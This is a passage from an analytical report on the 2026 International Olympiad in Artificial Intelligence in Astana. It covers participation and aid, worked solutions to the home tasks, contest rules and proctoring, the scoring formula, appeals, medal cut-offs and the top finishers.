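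One reason so few countries chose GAITE may be that its teams give up any chance of a medal. Belarus entered the main contest in its first year and won a silver and a bronze. A government or sponsor paying for the flights will probably prefer a chance of a medal to an award that few people have heard of. Still, for a student who has never trained a model, twelve hours with hints may be more useful than scoring close to zero in the main contest.

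### Money, coaching and computers

Financial aid is a more promising explanation for the growth. The IOAI more than doubled the number of countries it helps, to 40, so at least 21 more received support than in 2025. That is almost half of the 45 additional countries. This is an upper estimate of the extra aid's effect, because some of the supported countries might have come without it or might have paid their own way in earlier years.

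According to IOAI's *Financial Aid 2026* (2026), the aid covers travel, the participation fee or both, for one team of up to four students and one leader. It does not cover a second team, so a country that depends on aid can normally enter only four students to compete for medals, while a richer country can pay to enter eight.

The IOAI approved 40 of 43 applications for aid. Its committee considers financial need, diversity, motivation, how well the country organises its national round, and whether it is likely to return. Applicants must also use EduSpace for at least part of their first selection round. EduSpace is also the name of the organisation that selects Brazil's team, and Antonio Carlan, who is connected with it, sits on the Board that appoints the aid committee and approves its choices. The Board should explain why applicants must use this particular system, though a shared online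 system makes sense for countries that have none and may help the IOAI check that a selection took place.

Angola, Malawi and Mozambique are on the IOAI's accreditation list but did not come to Astana. Wealthy countries on the list, including Ireland, Luxembourg and Qatar, were also absent, so money does not account for every absence.

Coaching is harder to equalise than travel. Two of Russia's eight students came from Lyceum No. 22 in Novosibirsk. Both of Georgia's gold medallists attend the Komarov school in Tbilisi, which specialises in physics and mathematics. Talented students seek out such schools, which then give them good teachers and classmates who also enter olympiads, so it is hard to tell how much of their success is due to the school. A student without such a school nearby has to find the material alone, often in a foreign language.

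Private companies can sell help to those who can pay. The IOAI has stated that it does not organise or charge for bootcamps, training camps or workshops outside its official programme. It adds that such courses are optional and that attending one does not affect a student's eligibility or selection. The statement protects families from paying for a course because they think it is compulsory. It does not address the advantage a good course might give, and the IOAI could hardly ban private lessons.

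Computing matters for the same reason. In Beijing all contestants had identical GPUs during the rounds, but this did not equalise their practice in the months before. A student with a GPU at home or at school can test dozens of ideas in an evening and learn from each, while a student with an ordinary processor may get through only one. Anyone with a reliable internet connection can use GPUs on some websites for free, within limits. The Education Hub supplies useful practice problems, but students still need a machine to solve them on.

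### Girls

None of the participation counts for 2026 separates girls from boys, so the share of girls can't be calculated from them, nor can any change in it. On published team lists, all eight Russian students and the three Turkish medallists have men's names, but these are small groups of very successful students and may not reflect the balance among all 466 contestants.

The IOAI lists "IOAI diversity" as a criterion for financial aid but does not define it, so it could refer to regions of the world as easily as to girls. The 2025 rules do not require mixed teams. Mathematics and informatics have separate European olympiads for girls, but the IOAI has so far announced no equivalent among its regional contests. National organisers could start by publishing the number of girls at each stage of selection. If the share of girls fell from 40% in the first round to 10% in the final, organisers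 should look at what happens between the rounds, but if it were 10% from the start, the problem would lie in who hears about the contest or feels able to enter.

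## Tasks and working conditions in the individual contest

Contestants work on six problems over two days. The three problems in round one build on practice problems that students start at home a month earlier. The table combines the hours in the IOAI's *Schedule* with the home-round dates that the IOAI gave delegations in June.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Counts towards medals |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 July | Home round: three practice tasks | No |
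| 3 August, 7:30–9:30 | Practice session in the contest hall | No |
| 4 August, 9:00–15:00 | Round one: three problems that extend the home tasks | Yes |
| 6 August, 9:00–15:00 | Round two: three new problems | Yes |

The practice session was compulsory. Students used a similar session in Beijing the year before to get to know the hall and the contest system, and to ask permission to use items such as their own keyboard or a medical device. On contest days in Astana, contestants arrived between 8:00 and 8:30 and worked from 9:00 to 15:00 without a lunch break. The timetable reserved the 13:00 lunch for non-contestants, so contestants presumably had only snacks and water, which were provided in the hall under the 2025 rules.

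Contestants write in Python and mostly use Jupyter Notebook, according to Pokidaev. A notebook divides a program into blocks that the student runs one at a time, and the data and trained models stay in memory between runs, so a student can load a large dataset once and then rerun only the block that defines the model.

### What the problems demand

The tasks follow a published syllabus. In June, the IOAI named seven areas for technical preparation: machine learning, deep learning, computer vision, natural language processing, reinforcement learning, large language models and agentic AI. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards, and agentic AI covers systems that carry out several steps on their own. The areas overlap a lot. For example, detecting text written by a chatbot is a natural language processing task, but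 a good solution would normally also use deep learning and a language model.

The problems are meant to be unfamiliar, so knowing the syllabus is not enough. IOAI's *Call For Tasks*, which invites proposals for 2027, asks for unusual applications and for problems that take several insights to solve completely but reward partial solutions. The format has not changed, so these criteria probably describe the Astana problems fairly well.

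One problem in *awesome ioai tasks*, a community list, is a good example of a task with several insights. Students receive a list of classes, a set of unlabeled images, and captions that another model has generated for the images, and they have to train an image classifier. The first insight is that the captions can supply the missing labels, so an image whose caption contains "dog" goes into the class "dog". This step alone produces a working classifier, but it misses captions such as "a puppy on the grass". A better solution compares meanings, using a model that turns words into lists of numbers. Some captions will also be wrong, so a third improvement is to train the classifier, find images where its confident predictions differ from the labels, and remove or relabel them.

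The *Call For Tasks* also limits computing resources. A task should run in under ten minutes on a T4, a modest GPU that Nvidia released in 2018, and solution files should not exceed 1 GB. If the card performs 20 trillion operations a second, a language model with 100 million parameters could make about eight passes over 8,000 essays in that time. At four bytes per parameter, a 1 GB file holds 250 million parameters, which rules out large language models as solutions.

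Short runs also let students learn from their mistakes. In the two hours per problem, a student can complete at most twelve ten-minute runs, one after another. If each run took an hour, a single bug could use up half that time.

### The home round

The home round was also a trial run for the organisers. Delegations could send feedback and appeals about translation, the platform and the results until 17 July. The scientific committee met on 20 July, and the results were on the agenda of a community meeting on 22 July. Pokidaev writes that students had a month for the tasks, but that month probably includes the time between the end of the round and the trip to Astana.

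In 2025 the organisers asked contestants to do the home tasks individually and gave each team an account with enough GPU time (IOAI, 2025). They could hardly check who had written what at home. But the home results do not count, so a student who copies a solution gains nothing and arrives less prepared for round one.

Pokidaev describes two of the three home tasks for 2026. In one, contestants had to identify a hidden animal by asking yes-or-no questions. In the other, they trained a model to steer a delivery robot. His article does not cover the third task, or the metrics and file formats for the first two. The solutions below are therefore standard approaches to such problems, and the official ones may differ.

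### Twenty Questions with 1,400 animals

The contestant's program must identify a hidden animal from a list of roughly 1,400 by asking at most 15 yes-or-no questions. Eleven questions are enough if each one halves the number of remaining candidates, because eleven answers can distinguish 2^11 = 2,048 animals, while ten can distinguish only 2^10 = 1,024.

With 15 questions, the program can afford some that split the list unevenly. How uneven they can be depends on how much information each answer carries, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a perfect halving. If a share p of the remaining animals would get the answer "yes", the average information in the answer is

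h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

Identifying one of 1,400 equally likely animals takes log₂ 1,400 ≈ 10.45 bits. With 15 questions, each must provide about 0.70 bits on average. A question that splits the remaining animals 19% to 81% provides just enough.

However, this is an average. If a program always splits the list 19 to 81, each split gives a lot of information when the animal is in the smaller group and very little when it is in the larger one. The last column of the table shows the worst case, in which the animal is in the larger group every time.

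| Split | Bits per question | Bits from 15 questions, on average | Animals left in the unluckiest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 1 |
| 40–60 | 0.97 | 14.6 | 1 |
| 30–70 | 0.88 | 13.2 | about 7 |
| 19–81 | 0.70 | 10.5 | about 59 |
| 10–90 | 0.47 | 7.0 | about 288 |

With 19–81 splits throughout, the program would have more than one candidate left in roughly four games out of ten. To find the animal every time, it needs splits no worse than about 39–61.

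Such splits are easy to find at first. Questions such as whether the animal is a mammal, lives in water, or is larger than a cat each divide a long list reasonably well. Good splits become harder to find later, because a list of 1,400 animals must include many close relatives. When four kinds of antelope remain, the program needs a question that splits them into two pairs, and few simple questions do. Questions also overlap, so once the program knows that the animal has feathers, it learns nothing new by asking whether it lays eggs.

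The program could ask whether the animal's name comes before "lizard" in the alphabet. If it has the list of animals, each question like this halves the remaining candidates, and eleven are enough to identify the animal. The task may well forbid such questions. If a language model gives the answers, it may also make mistakes about spelling that it would not make about physical traits such as feathers.

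Uncertain answers are a bigger problem. People could reasonably disagree about whether a hippopotamus is an aquatic animal, and a language model might answer differently depending on the wording. If a program crosses out animals after each answer, a single wrong answer permanently removes the right animal. If 5% of answers are wrong, the chance that eleven in a row are right is 0.95^11, or about 57%.

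The remedy is to keep every animal on the list and give each one a probability. After each answer, the program applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each animal's probability by the chance that the animal would have produced that answer, then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose three animals are equally likely, and the chance of a "yes" to "Does it live in water?" is 98% for a dolphin, 60% for a hippopotamus and 1% for a camel. After a "yes", the dolphin has a probability of 62%, the hippopotamus 38% and the camel 0.6%. Later answers can still put the hippopotamus ahead.

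Uncertainty also changes which questions are worth asking. The information in a question is now h of the overall chance of a "yes", minus the average of h of each animal's chance. If half the animals would certainly get a "yes" and the other half a "no", the question gives one bit. If the chances in the two halves are 90% and 10%, it gives 0.53 bits. If every animal has a 50% chance, as might happen with a vague question like "Is it interesting?", the answers split evenly but carry no information.

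Even with ideal questions, fifteen answers with an error rate of 10% carry only about 8 bits, enough to single out one animal among about 250 but not among 1,400. Even in theory, the four spare questions can make up for wrong answers only if the error rate stays below about 5.4%.

A workable solution would begin with a few hundred clear questions and estimate, for every animal and every question, the chance of a "yes". With 500 questions, that means 700,000 estimates. A language model producing 100 a second would need almost two hours, which is fine in a two-week home round but takes up almost a third of a six-hour contest. During the game, the program picks the question expected to give the most information, updates the probabilities after the answer and repeats. After 15 answers, it names the most likely animal. Choosing the best question one step at a time usually comes close to the best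 sequence of 15, but does not always find it.

### The delivery robot

In the second home task, the robot has to reach a package and then take it to the correct destination without hitting obstacles. Nobody needs to label the right move in every situation. The program can try moves, receive a reward when it does well, and gradually prefer the moves that lead to rewards. This is reinforcement learning, and it has three basic ingredients:

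- The **state** is everything the robot needs to know to choose its next move. Here that means its own position, where the package and the obstacles are, the destination, and whether it is already carrying the package.
- An **action** is a possible move, such as going one square left or picking up the package.
- The **reward** is a number that the program receives after an action, such as 10 points for a correct delivery and −1 for hitting a wall.

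The state needs to include whether the robot is carrying the package, which is easy to forget. Suppose the package is at the left end of a corridor and the destination is at the right end. In the middle, the robot should go left before it has picked up the package and right afterwards. If the state contains only the robot's position, both situations look the same and no single rule is right for both.

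A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. One way to improve it is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each move, the program updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α controls how far each update moves the estimate, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less, so short routes are better than long ones.

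In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, the reward for putting the package down at the destination is 10, and all estimates start at zero. After the first successful delivery, the estimate for putting the package down there rises to 5. Nothing else changes, since no other move earned a reward. On the second delivery, the step onto the destination square leads to a state worth 5, so its estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. On the third, the estimate for the step before that rises to about 1. The effect of the reward spreads back one step per delivery, and after many deliveries the three estimates settle at 10, 9 and 8.1. The policy is then to choose the action with the highest estimate. During training the robot should also make some random moves, perhaps one in ten, or it may never discover a better route than the first one it finds.

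The first delivery is the hard part because a robot moving at random may take thousands of steps before it happens to pick up the package, carry it to the right square and put it down. Stanford's *CS224R Spring 2026 Homework 2* (2026), from a course in reinforcement learning, sets a similar problem. A robot has to pick up a tool and hammer in a nail, and it receives a reward of 1 only when it has completed the whole task.

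Adding a reward for picking up the package is a natural fix, but it can lead the robot to stop delivering. If every pick-up earns a bonus of 5 points and dropping the package carries no penalty, the robot can pick it up and put it down forever. At γ = 0.9, this loop is worth 5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 26 points, far more than the 10 points for a delivery, so Q-learning would learn the loop instead. The contestant can prevent this by subtracting the bonus whenever the robot puts the package down in the wrong place.

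A table of estimates can also get very large. On a 10 by 10 grid, the robot can be in 100 places, the package in 101 (any square, or on board the robot) and the destination in 100. That makes about a million states and, with six actions, about six million estimates to learn, even if the obstacles never move. The table also has no learned estimates for states the robot has never visited. A neural network can do better because it can learn to make the same move almost anywhere on the grid when the package is three squares to the left.

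Some versions of the problem need no learning. In *Solving Bellman Equations in a Stochastic Shortest Path Problem of Package Delivery*, Li solves one in which a drone collects and delivers a package while avoiding trees and angry residents who try to shoot it down. The program knows the map and the probability of every outcome, so it can calculate the best policy directly, for instance by value iteration. This method starts with a guess of the expected number of steps from each state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with one step plus the lowest expected number of steps remaining after it, until the numbers stop changing. If the moves always succeed, an ordinary shortest-path algorithm is enough.

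The IOAI asked students to *train* a model, which suggests that the robot had to handle unfamiliar layouts or could not see the whole map. In that case, a good approach would combine the two methods. The contestant would generate a thousand practice maps, solve them with a shortest-path algorithm, and train a network to copy the moves. At 30 moves per map, that gives 30,000 labelled examples without any random steps. However, the network learns only about squares on good routes, so it may choose bad moves after one wrong turn. To correct this, the contestant can let the network steer, record the squares it reaches, compute the right move from each, and add these examples to the training data.

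### The six contest problems

The 2025 rules described round one as an "extension and continuation" of the home tasks. For a task like Twenty Questions, a natural extension would be to allow fewer questions or make the answers less reliable. A student who had raised the home solution's score without understanding why it worked would have to start again instead of adapting it.

The problems in Astana covered machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing, according to DKNews.kz. The one on detecting text generated by language models is the easiest to analyse, because the problem is well known. There are three standard approaches:

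1. Count short sequences of letters and words in each text, and train a simple classifier on the counts. This takes minutes and is a good first submission.
2. Measure how predictable the text is. A language model estimates the probability of each next word, and machine-written text tends to use likelier words. If the typical word has a probability of 1 in 10 in one text and 1 in 25 in another, the first is more likely to be the machine's.
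3. Take a language model that has already been trained on a lot of text, and train it further on the labelled examples.

The three methods make different mistakes, so averaging their outputs will often beat the best of them. The main risk is a hidden test set with texts from a chatbot that is not in the training data. A contestant who knows which chatbot wrote each text can prepare by training on texts from all but one chatbot and validating on texts from the one left out.

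News reports and interviews give almost no details about the other five problems. Readers can look for the data, metrics and solutions in the IOAI's task repository, since the *Call For Tasks* lists the 2026 problems as already published. The IOAI published a statement and a reference solution for each 2025 problem, so students can use them as mock exams. They should be good practice, because the IOAI told companies entering AI systems to expect problems similar in nature to those of 2025.

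### Computers, software and websites

The exact limits for 2026 are in a technical appendix to the contest rules. The IOAI's June slides list the appendix's headings, including libraries, hardware, allowed websites and evaluation limits, but not the limits themselves. The details below come from the IOAI's rules for Beijing in 2025, and some may have changed.

In Beijing, contestants used laptops supplied by the organisers and identical GPUs with at least 24 GB of memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages. In theory, 24 GB is enough to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the training data and intermediate results also take up memory, so a few hundred million is more realistic.

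Students read the tasks, ran their notebooks and submitted solutions through a web platform called Bohrium. They could also use the code editors VSCode and PyCharm. Depending on the task, they had to submit code, trained models or predictions. All training had to finish within the six hours, so a student who started a long run too late could have nothing to submit.

The permitted libraries covered most ordinary work:

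- PyTorch for neural networks, and scikit-learn for simpler models
- XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM, which combine many small decision trees and work well on tables of data
- Transformers, spaCy and NLTK for language
- OpenCV, Pillow and torchvision for images
- NumPy, pandas and plotting tools for handling and inspecting data

TensorFlow and Keras, the main alternatives to PyTorch, were not available. IOAI's *Second Version of the Contest Rules Is Here* explains that, to keep the contest educational, the organisers left out tools that automatically tune settings or choose models. They also said they had avoided libraries that hide much of the work of building a neural network. They did not apply this principle very strictly, since the final list included PyTorch Lightning, which takes over much of the training loop.

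Contestants could use only the documentation sites of the main libraries, the Python websites, Hugging Face (which hosts models and datasets) and a translation service. They were not allowed to log in or post questions. The organisers had removed GitHub and Stack Overflow from an earlier list because students could have used them to bring code from the home round into the hall. They also turned down a request for access to arXiv, where researchers post new papers.

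The 2025 rules allowed contestants to visit Hugging Face, but also stated that their machines had no internet connection and could not download trained models. This probably means that students could read the documentation in a browser but could not fetch files for their programs. They could still use models that came with the installed libraries, such as the ResNet image classifiers in torchvision, so knowing which models were already on the machine was an advantage.

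During the round, contestants could see their own validation score on each task, along with the baseline and the best raw score anyone had reached so far. They could not see the ranking, although people outside the hall could follow it live. Knowing the best score helps a student decide where to spend the next hour. A student who has 0.60 on a task when the best score is 0.92, for example, must have missed an idea.

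### AI assistants

The 2025 rules allowed one assistant, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024. Contestants used it inside Bohrium, with at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per query, or roughly 3,000 words of English. The rules banned every other chatbot and coding assistant, as well as any connection from a student's program to an outside model, unless a task allowed it.

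The choice of model restricted students more than the token limit did. An error message or a request for a function that computes a metric fits easily into 4,000 tokens, and the rules set no limit on the number of queries, so a student could break a large problem into small questions. But GPT-4o-mini was already far behind the best models in August 2025. It could help a student who had forgotten a command, but was much less likely to find the key idea of a new problem.

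The technical appendix for 2026 has a section on language models. The June slides show only its heading, "LLMs", so it is unclear whether contestants in Astana had GPT-4o-mini, a newer model or no assistant at all. The organisers had promised in the 2025 announcement to tell delegations about any change of model as early as possible. Any difference in the assistance allowed would affect comparisons of results between years, because a stronger assistant would narrow the gap between students who program fluently and those who do not.

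There is a good case for allowing a weak assistant. Professional programmers use them, and a student who reads English slowly would otherwise lose time reading documentation. With a strong assistant, the medals could depend on who asks it the best questions.

No such limits apply during preparation. One member of the Russian team used AI to clarify particular questions while training for Astana, according to Life.ru. The student said the system rarely made mistakes and that he noticed them himself. A beginner would find them harder to spot without some knowledge of machine learning.

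### Translation, quarantine and monitoring

Team leaders translate each task from English on the morning of the round. Published times for the translation session differ by an hour, but IOAI's *Schedule* gives 6:00 to 9:00, which matches the 2025 rule that translation starts three hours before the contest.

Under the 2025 rules, team leaders translated the tasks on laptops from the host, which could access only a translation website. If the website did not support their language, they received a GPT-4 draft, which they could edit. Leaders who shared a language could work together. In the hall, each student had the English original on screen and all the translations on paper, so students could check odd sentences against the English.

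A team leader who translates a task could easily slip in a hint. The rules forbade this. The organisers shared all the translations with the other team leaders as soon as the contest began and published them afterwards, so a rival who reads the same language could spot an extra sentence. This check works well for Spanish or Russian, but less well for a language that only one delegation reads.

The leaders saw the problems up to three hours before the students, who kept their phones until they entered the hall. The leaders therefore handed over their phones and computers for the session and signed a promise not to reveal anything before the end of the round. They got their devices back after the session but still could not discuss the tasks, and a breach could disqualify the whole team.

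From then on, security depended on controls inside the hall. Contestants could not bring phones, calculators, books, storage devices or anything with Bluetooth. The organisers watched and recorded the students' screens live, and assistants wrote down anything suspicious for the scientific committee. Isolation mattered even more in 2026, because the tasks were available outside the hall while the students were still working. IOAI (2026) stated that the organisers would publish each round's problems online for the AI systems at the start of the round, so a student with a hidden phone could in principle have received a solution from an AI system within the hour.

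The organisers may add more proctoring software. At the June meeting, the IOAI mentioned an app called LateranAI in connection with Zerui Wang, a former contestant from Singapore, but it is unclear whether anyone used the app in Astana.

Students could ask about the wording of a task, but the 2025 rules limited the committee's replies to "yes", "no", a reference to a section of the task or the rules, a reminder to look at the data and baseline first, a statement that the Python environment could not be changed, and a request to rephrase the question as a yes-or-no question. The committee sent any substantial answer to everyone. These rules prevent one student from getting more help than another, but they are hard on a student who does not understand the problem well enough to ask a yes-or-no question.

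### How hard the contestants found it

Kirill Labzin, one of the Russian gold medallists, told Vesti that the problems were difficult but interesting and called for unusual methods. Labzin found the second day slightly harder than the first. This fits the format, since all the contestants had spent part of July on the themes of round one, while the problems in round two were new.

The Russian team prepared for the time pressure with mock rounds. One student told Life.ru that these rounds lasted three or four hours, perhaps even five. Another gold medallist, Nikita Pudovkin, told Vesti that the team had also practised under conditions that the IOAI had introduced over the past year. He did not say what these conditions were, but his remark suggests that the 2025 rules may not all have applied in Astana.

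Labzin and Pudovkin both won gold after two months of training, so their accounts probably understate how hard the problems were for most contestants. Even so, Pudovkin thought at one point during round one that he could not win gold. After leaving the hall, he saw the full table of results and realised that "everyone did badly". Because medals depend on rank, this restored his confidence, and he did well on the second day.

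## How scores and medals are worked out

Each of the six problems is worth up to 100 points, so a perfect total is 600. Medals depend on the combined score from both rounds, as The Times of Central Asia reported during the event.

The scoring formula below comes from the IOAI rules for Beijing in 2025. IOAI says the scientific committee presented updates to the contest rules in June 2026, but it is unclear whether they changed the formula. The 2025 medal rule probably still applied, because it fits the number of medals awarded in Astana exactly.

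### From a raw result to points

The problems use different metrics. One student's text detector might have an accuracy of 85%, while another problem counts successful deliveries by a robot. These results can't simply be added up, so the organisers first rescale each one:

normalised score = 100 × (submission − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)

The maximum is either the best raw result of any contestant or 0.9 times the result of the committee's nearly optimal solution, whichever is larger. If a problem has several parts, the organisers add up the points for the parts and round the sum to two decimal places.

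In the official example, the baseline has an accuracy of 60%, a student reaches 85%, the committee's solution reaches 95% and the best contestant reaches 90%. Since 0.9 × 95 is only 85.5, the best contestant sets the maximum, and the student's score is

100 × (85 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 83.33.

If the best contestant had reached 95% instead, the same submission would have earned

100 × (85 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 71.43.

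The student's program is as good as before, but it earns 12 points fewer because the leader improved from 90% to 95%. The leader gets 100 points in both cases, but the improvement cuts everyone else's score on that problem by a seventh.

This does not affect the order of contestants on a single problem, because all their scores shrink by the same factor. It can affect the order of their totals. Suppose student A is better at the first of two problems and student B at the second:

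| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on problem 1 | 85% | 76% |
| Points on problem 2 | 40 | 68 |
| Total if the best result on problem 1 is 90% | 123.33 | 121.33 |
| Total if the best result on problem 1 is 95% | 111.43 | 113.71 |

A third contestant's result can decide which of two others finishes ahead, because an exceptional result on one problem makes that problem count for less in ranking everyone else. This hurts contestants who were relying on that problem.

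The formula refers only to contestants, so a very strong entry in the AI Models Track should not have lowered any student's score.

The committee's solution matters when nobody does well. If the best contestant in the example had reached only 70%, they would earn 39 points, because the maximum would be 85.5%. Without this rule, the best contestant would earn the full 100 points for even a small improvement on the baseline.

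However, the protection varies from problem to problem because the factor of 0.9 applies to the raw result. With a baseline of 60% and a committee solution of 95%, a student has to cover 73% of the gap between them to reach 85.5%. With a baseline of 90% and the same committee solution, 85.5% is below the baseline and has no effect. A contestant who reached 91% could then earn 100 points for beating the baseline by one percentage point.

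Metrics where a lower number is better cause another problem. If the committee's solution has an average error of 10, then 0.9 times that is 9, which is better than the committee's own result. The organisers can avoid this by converting errors into a score that rises with quality, but the 2025 rules do not cover the case. They also do not cover submissions that do worse than the baseline, which the formula gives a negative score. The organisers presumably count these as zero. A student can avoid a negative score by submitting the baseline, which the task statement usually includes.

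### Provisional and final scores

Students see provisional scores from the validation set during the round, but their final scores are calculated on the test set. In Beijing, each team leader received their own students' raw and normalised test results on paper after the contest. The organisers recommended not sharing them with other teams until the closing ceremony. If Astana did the same, the full table that reassured Pudovkin after round one showed provisional scores.

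A student's rank can change between the two tables through luck alone. If each hidden set has 1,000 items, a model with a true accuracy of 85% will typically score about 1.6 percentage points higher or lower on one set than on the other. On a scale from 60% to 90%, that difference is worth about 5 points. With 10,000 items in each set, the typical difference would be worth less than 2 points.

A student can lose more points by overfitting to the validation set. Suppose one student tries fifty versions of a model and submits the one with the best validation result, 86%. Another tries three versions and gets 85%. On the test set, the first student's model falls to 83% and the second's stays at 85%. With a maximum of 90%, the first student drops from 86.67 points to 76.67 and falls behind the second, who has 83.33. A cap on the number of submissions would reduce this risk, and the evaluation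 limits for 2026 may include one.

The maximum can change too. If the leader's 95% on the validation set becomes 90% on the test set, and nobody else does better, students whose results stay the same gain points on that problem. A student therefore can't work out a final score from the provisional one, even if their model performs equally well on both sets.

### Appeals

In Astana, appeals about round one opened through an online form at 15:00 on 4 August, when the round ended. IOAI's *Appeals* describes the previous year's procedure. Only a team leader could appeal, for one student or for the whole team. The deadline for both rounds was 11 a.m. on 7 August. The jury reviewed each appeal and could ask for more information or meet the leader and the student.

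An appeal could lower a score as well as raise it, and a team could not appeal twice about the same issue. Both rules discourage leaders from appealing just in case.

IOAI's *International Jury and HSC* lists 15 people for 2026, including the host's scientific committee. The chair was Yova Kementchedjhieva, a language-processing researcher at MBZUAI who also chaired the first jury in 2024. The jury both scores the solutions and hears appeals, so it reviews its own work. It reports its decisions on appeals to the General Assembly, which has no vote on them under the procedure.

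A team that still disagrees after the jury's decision cannot appeal to anyone else. There are practical reasons for this, since the jury knows the problems best and the closing ceremony in Astana took place the day after round two. But a small panel of people who had not scored the problem in question would be fairer, and with 15 people to choose from, it should be possible to form one.

A successful appeal can also affect students who did not appeal. If the jury raises the best result on a problem from 90% to 95%, the formula reduces everyone else's points. The organisers therefore need to settle all appeals before they set the medal cut-offs. The scientific committee of the International Chemistry Olympiad (2026) listed the steps in that order on its agenda.

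### The medal cut-offs

The 2025 rules set each cut-off at the highest score that gives medals to at least a certain share of contestants:

- at least one-twelfth receive gold
- at least one-quarter receive gold or silver
- at least one-half receive a medal of any colour

This makes the ratio of gold to silver to bronze about 1:2:3. The International Mathematical Olympiad uses the same ratio, according to *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026).

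The organisers in Astana awarded 37 gold, 73 silver and 110 bronze medals. These would have been too few to meet the minimums if all 466 students had sat the individual contest. The table compares the medals with the minimums for three published numbers of contestants.

| Contestants | Gold | Gold or silver | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 471 | 40 | 118 | 236 |
| 466 | 39 | 117 | 233 |
| 440 | 37 | 110 | 220 |
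| **Medals awarded** | **37** | **110** | **220** |

*7 Vietnamese students win medals at International AI Olympiad* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) gives the highest number, 471 students in the individual contest. *Singapore Students Win 13 Gold Medals, 13 Silver Medals, 8 Bronze Medals* (Ministry of Education, Singapore, 2026) gives the lowest, which fits the number of gold, silver and bronze medals awarded. Under the 2025 rule, 441 contestants would have required a 221st medal, and 438 would have produced only 219 medals unless students tied at the cut-off. So if that rule applied, the main contest almost certainly had 439 or 440 contestants.

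The remaining 26 or so were probably in the GAITE contest. The seven countries that were members in late June could have sent up to 28 students to it.

The ministry's figure of 95 countries is less certain. It may also exclude GAITE, in which case 13 countries took part in that simpler contest, with an average of two students each. That would be nearly twice as many countries as in June, when delegations could still switch. JetBrains also gives 95 countries and 440 students. The medals make it more likely that at least the 440 refers to students who competed, although both figures had looked like an early registration count.

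Leaving the GAITE students out of the ranking reduces the number of medals. If all 466 students had been ranked together, the rule would have given at least two more golds, five more silvers and six more bronzes. Most of these would probably have gone to experienced teams, since GAITE students would rarely have finished near the top.

Even a student who scores zero counts as a contestant, so every twelve additional contestants add about one gold medal, however weak they are.

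### Ties, honourable mentions and trophies

Each cut-off is a score, so students with equal totals get the same medal. If the student in 37th place had 312.40 points and the next two had the same total, all three would win gold and there would be 39 golds.

Such ties should be rare because totals have two decimal places, which allows about 60,000 possible values between 0 and 600. At the mathematical olympiad, students earn whole points on six problems worth seven points each, so only 43 totals are possible. Its 666 contestants in 2026 averaged about 15 per possible total.

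The two olympiads also treat large ties differently. Myers explains that at the mathematical olympiad, no more than half of the contestants may win medals unless two-thirds of the jury agree. A large tie at the bronze cut-off can therefore leave well under half with a medal. The IOAI rule always rounds up, and the jury cannot choose the cut-off.

The IOAI rule would fail only if the problems were so hard that fewer than half of the contestants scored above zero. The bronze cut-off would then be zero, and everyone would win a medal.

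A student without a medal receives an honourable mention if, on at least one of the two days, fewer than half of the contestants scored higher. With 440 contestants, this means finishing 220th or better on one day. A student who came 150th in round one and 380th in round two would probably miss a medal but get the mention. If every student had the same rank on both days, nobody would receive one, so the award mainly goes to students with uneven results. This seems to help newcomers, who may do badly on one day because of nerves or an unfamiliar kind of problem.

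The three contestants with the highest totals also receive trophies for first, second and third place. The rules include no tie-break for these, but ties will be rare because scores have two decimal places.

### Comparing medals from different years

The IOAI's medal cut-offs adjust to the difficulty of the problems, so they fall if everyone does badly. If the thresholds were fixed in advance, for example at 400 points for gold, the committee would have to predict how hard six new problems would be for several hundred teenagers. If it guessed wrong, there might be three golds one year and a hundred the next.

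The disadvantage is that a gold medal does not mark the same ability every year. Beijing had 310 students, so the rule allowed at most 26 golds, barring ties, compared with 37 in Astana. If none of the 130 additional contestants in Astana was good enough for the top 37, a student who came 30th in both years would have won silver in Beijing and gold in Astana. If instead many of them came from strong countries sending second teams, gold could have become harder to win.

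A total of 350 points may reflect very different work in different years, because the problems are new each time and the best contestants help set the scale. To compare ability across years, the organisers would have to reuse some problems and keep them secret in between, which would conflict with their practice of publishing problems for students to learn from.

The relative rule is the better choice for a contest, because a contest's main purpose is to rank the students taking part. Comparing medals from different years matters more to universities. Ateneo de Manila University, Nanyang Technological University and MBZUAI consider IOAI medals in admissions or scholarships, according to AlphaGalileo, and they may receive applications from medallists of different years at the same time. They would learn more from a student's rank and the number of contestants than from the colour of the medal.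 In Astana, silver went to everyone from about 38th to 110th place, and the first and last silver medallists may differ more than the last gold medallist and the first silver medallist do.

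## The results by student and by country

### The top three

Artem Gorokhov of Russia finished first, Dauzhan Beketov of Kazakhstan second and Shao Zixi of China third. DKNews.kz's *IOAI 2026: Kazakhstan Student Among World's Top Three* gives the order without the scores, and the IOAI does not appear to have published a full list of results, so Gorokhov's winning margin is unclear.

Gorokhov attends Lyceum No. 239 in St Petersburg, which specialises in physics and mathematics. He had another year of school left, so he could compete again in Singapore in 2027, as could his teammate Nikita Pudovkin. The other six are leaving school, so Russia will need a largely new team.

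Beketov, who goes to Lyceum No. 165 in Almaty, won only a bronze in Beijing the year before, according to Astana Hub, which means he finished no higher than about 72nd. Two of the three Kazakhs who won gold in Beijing seem to have dropped to a silver and a bronze in Astana, although different spellings of the names make this slightly uncertain. A year's practice and luck with the six problems each explain some of these changes.

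Shao and Fan Tingxuan, who won a silver, both study at Nanjing Foreign Language School. In Yangtse Evening Post's *历史突破！南外学子获国际人工智能奥林匹克竞赛金牌* (2026), Shao called the contest a milestone rather than a destination, and said that a new field of research cannot stop at competitions. In Beijing, the students in second and third place, Kieran Chai and Wang Jiayu, also came from the same school, NUS High School in Singapore, according to NTU Singapore's *NTU-trained high schoolers win big at International Olympiad in AI* (2025).

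### The country table

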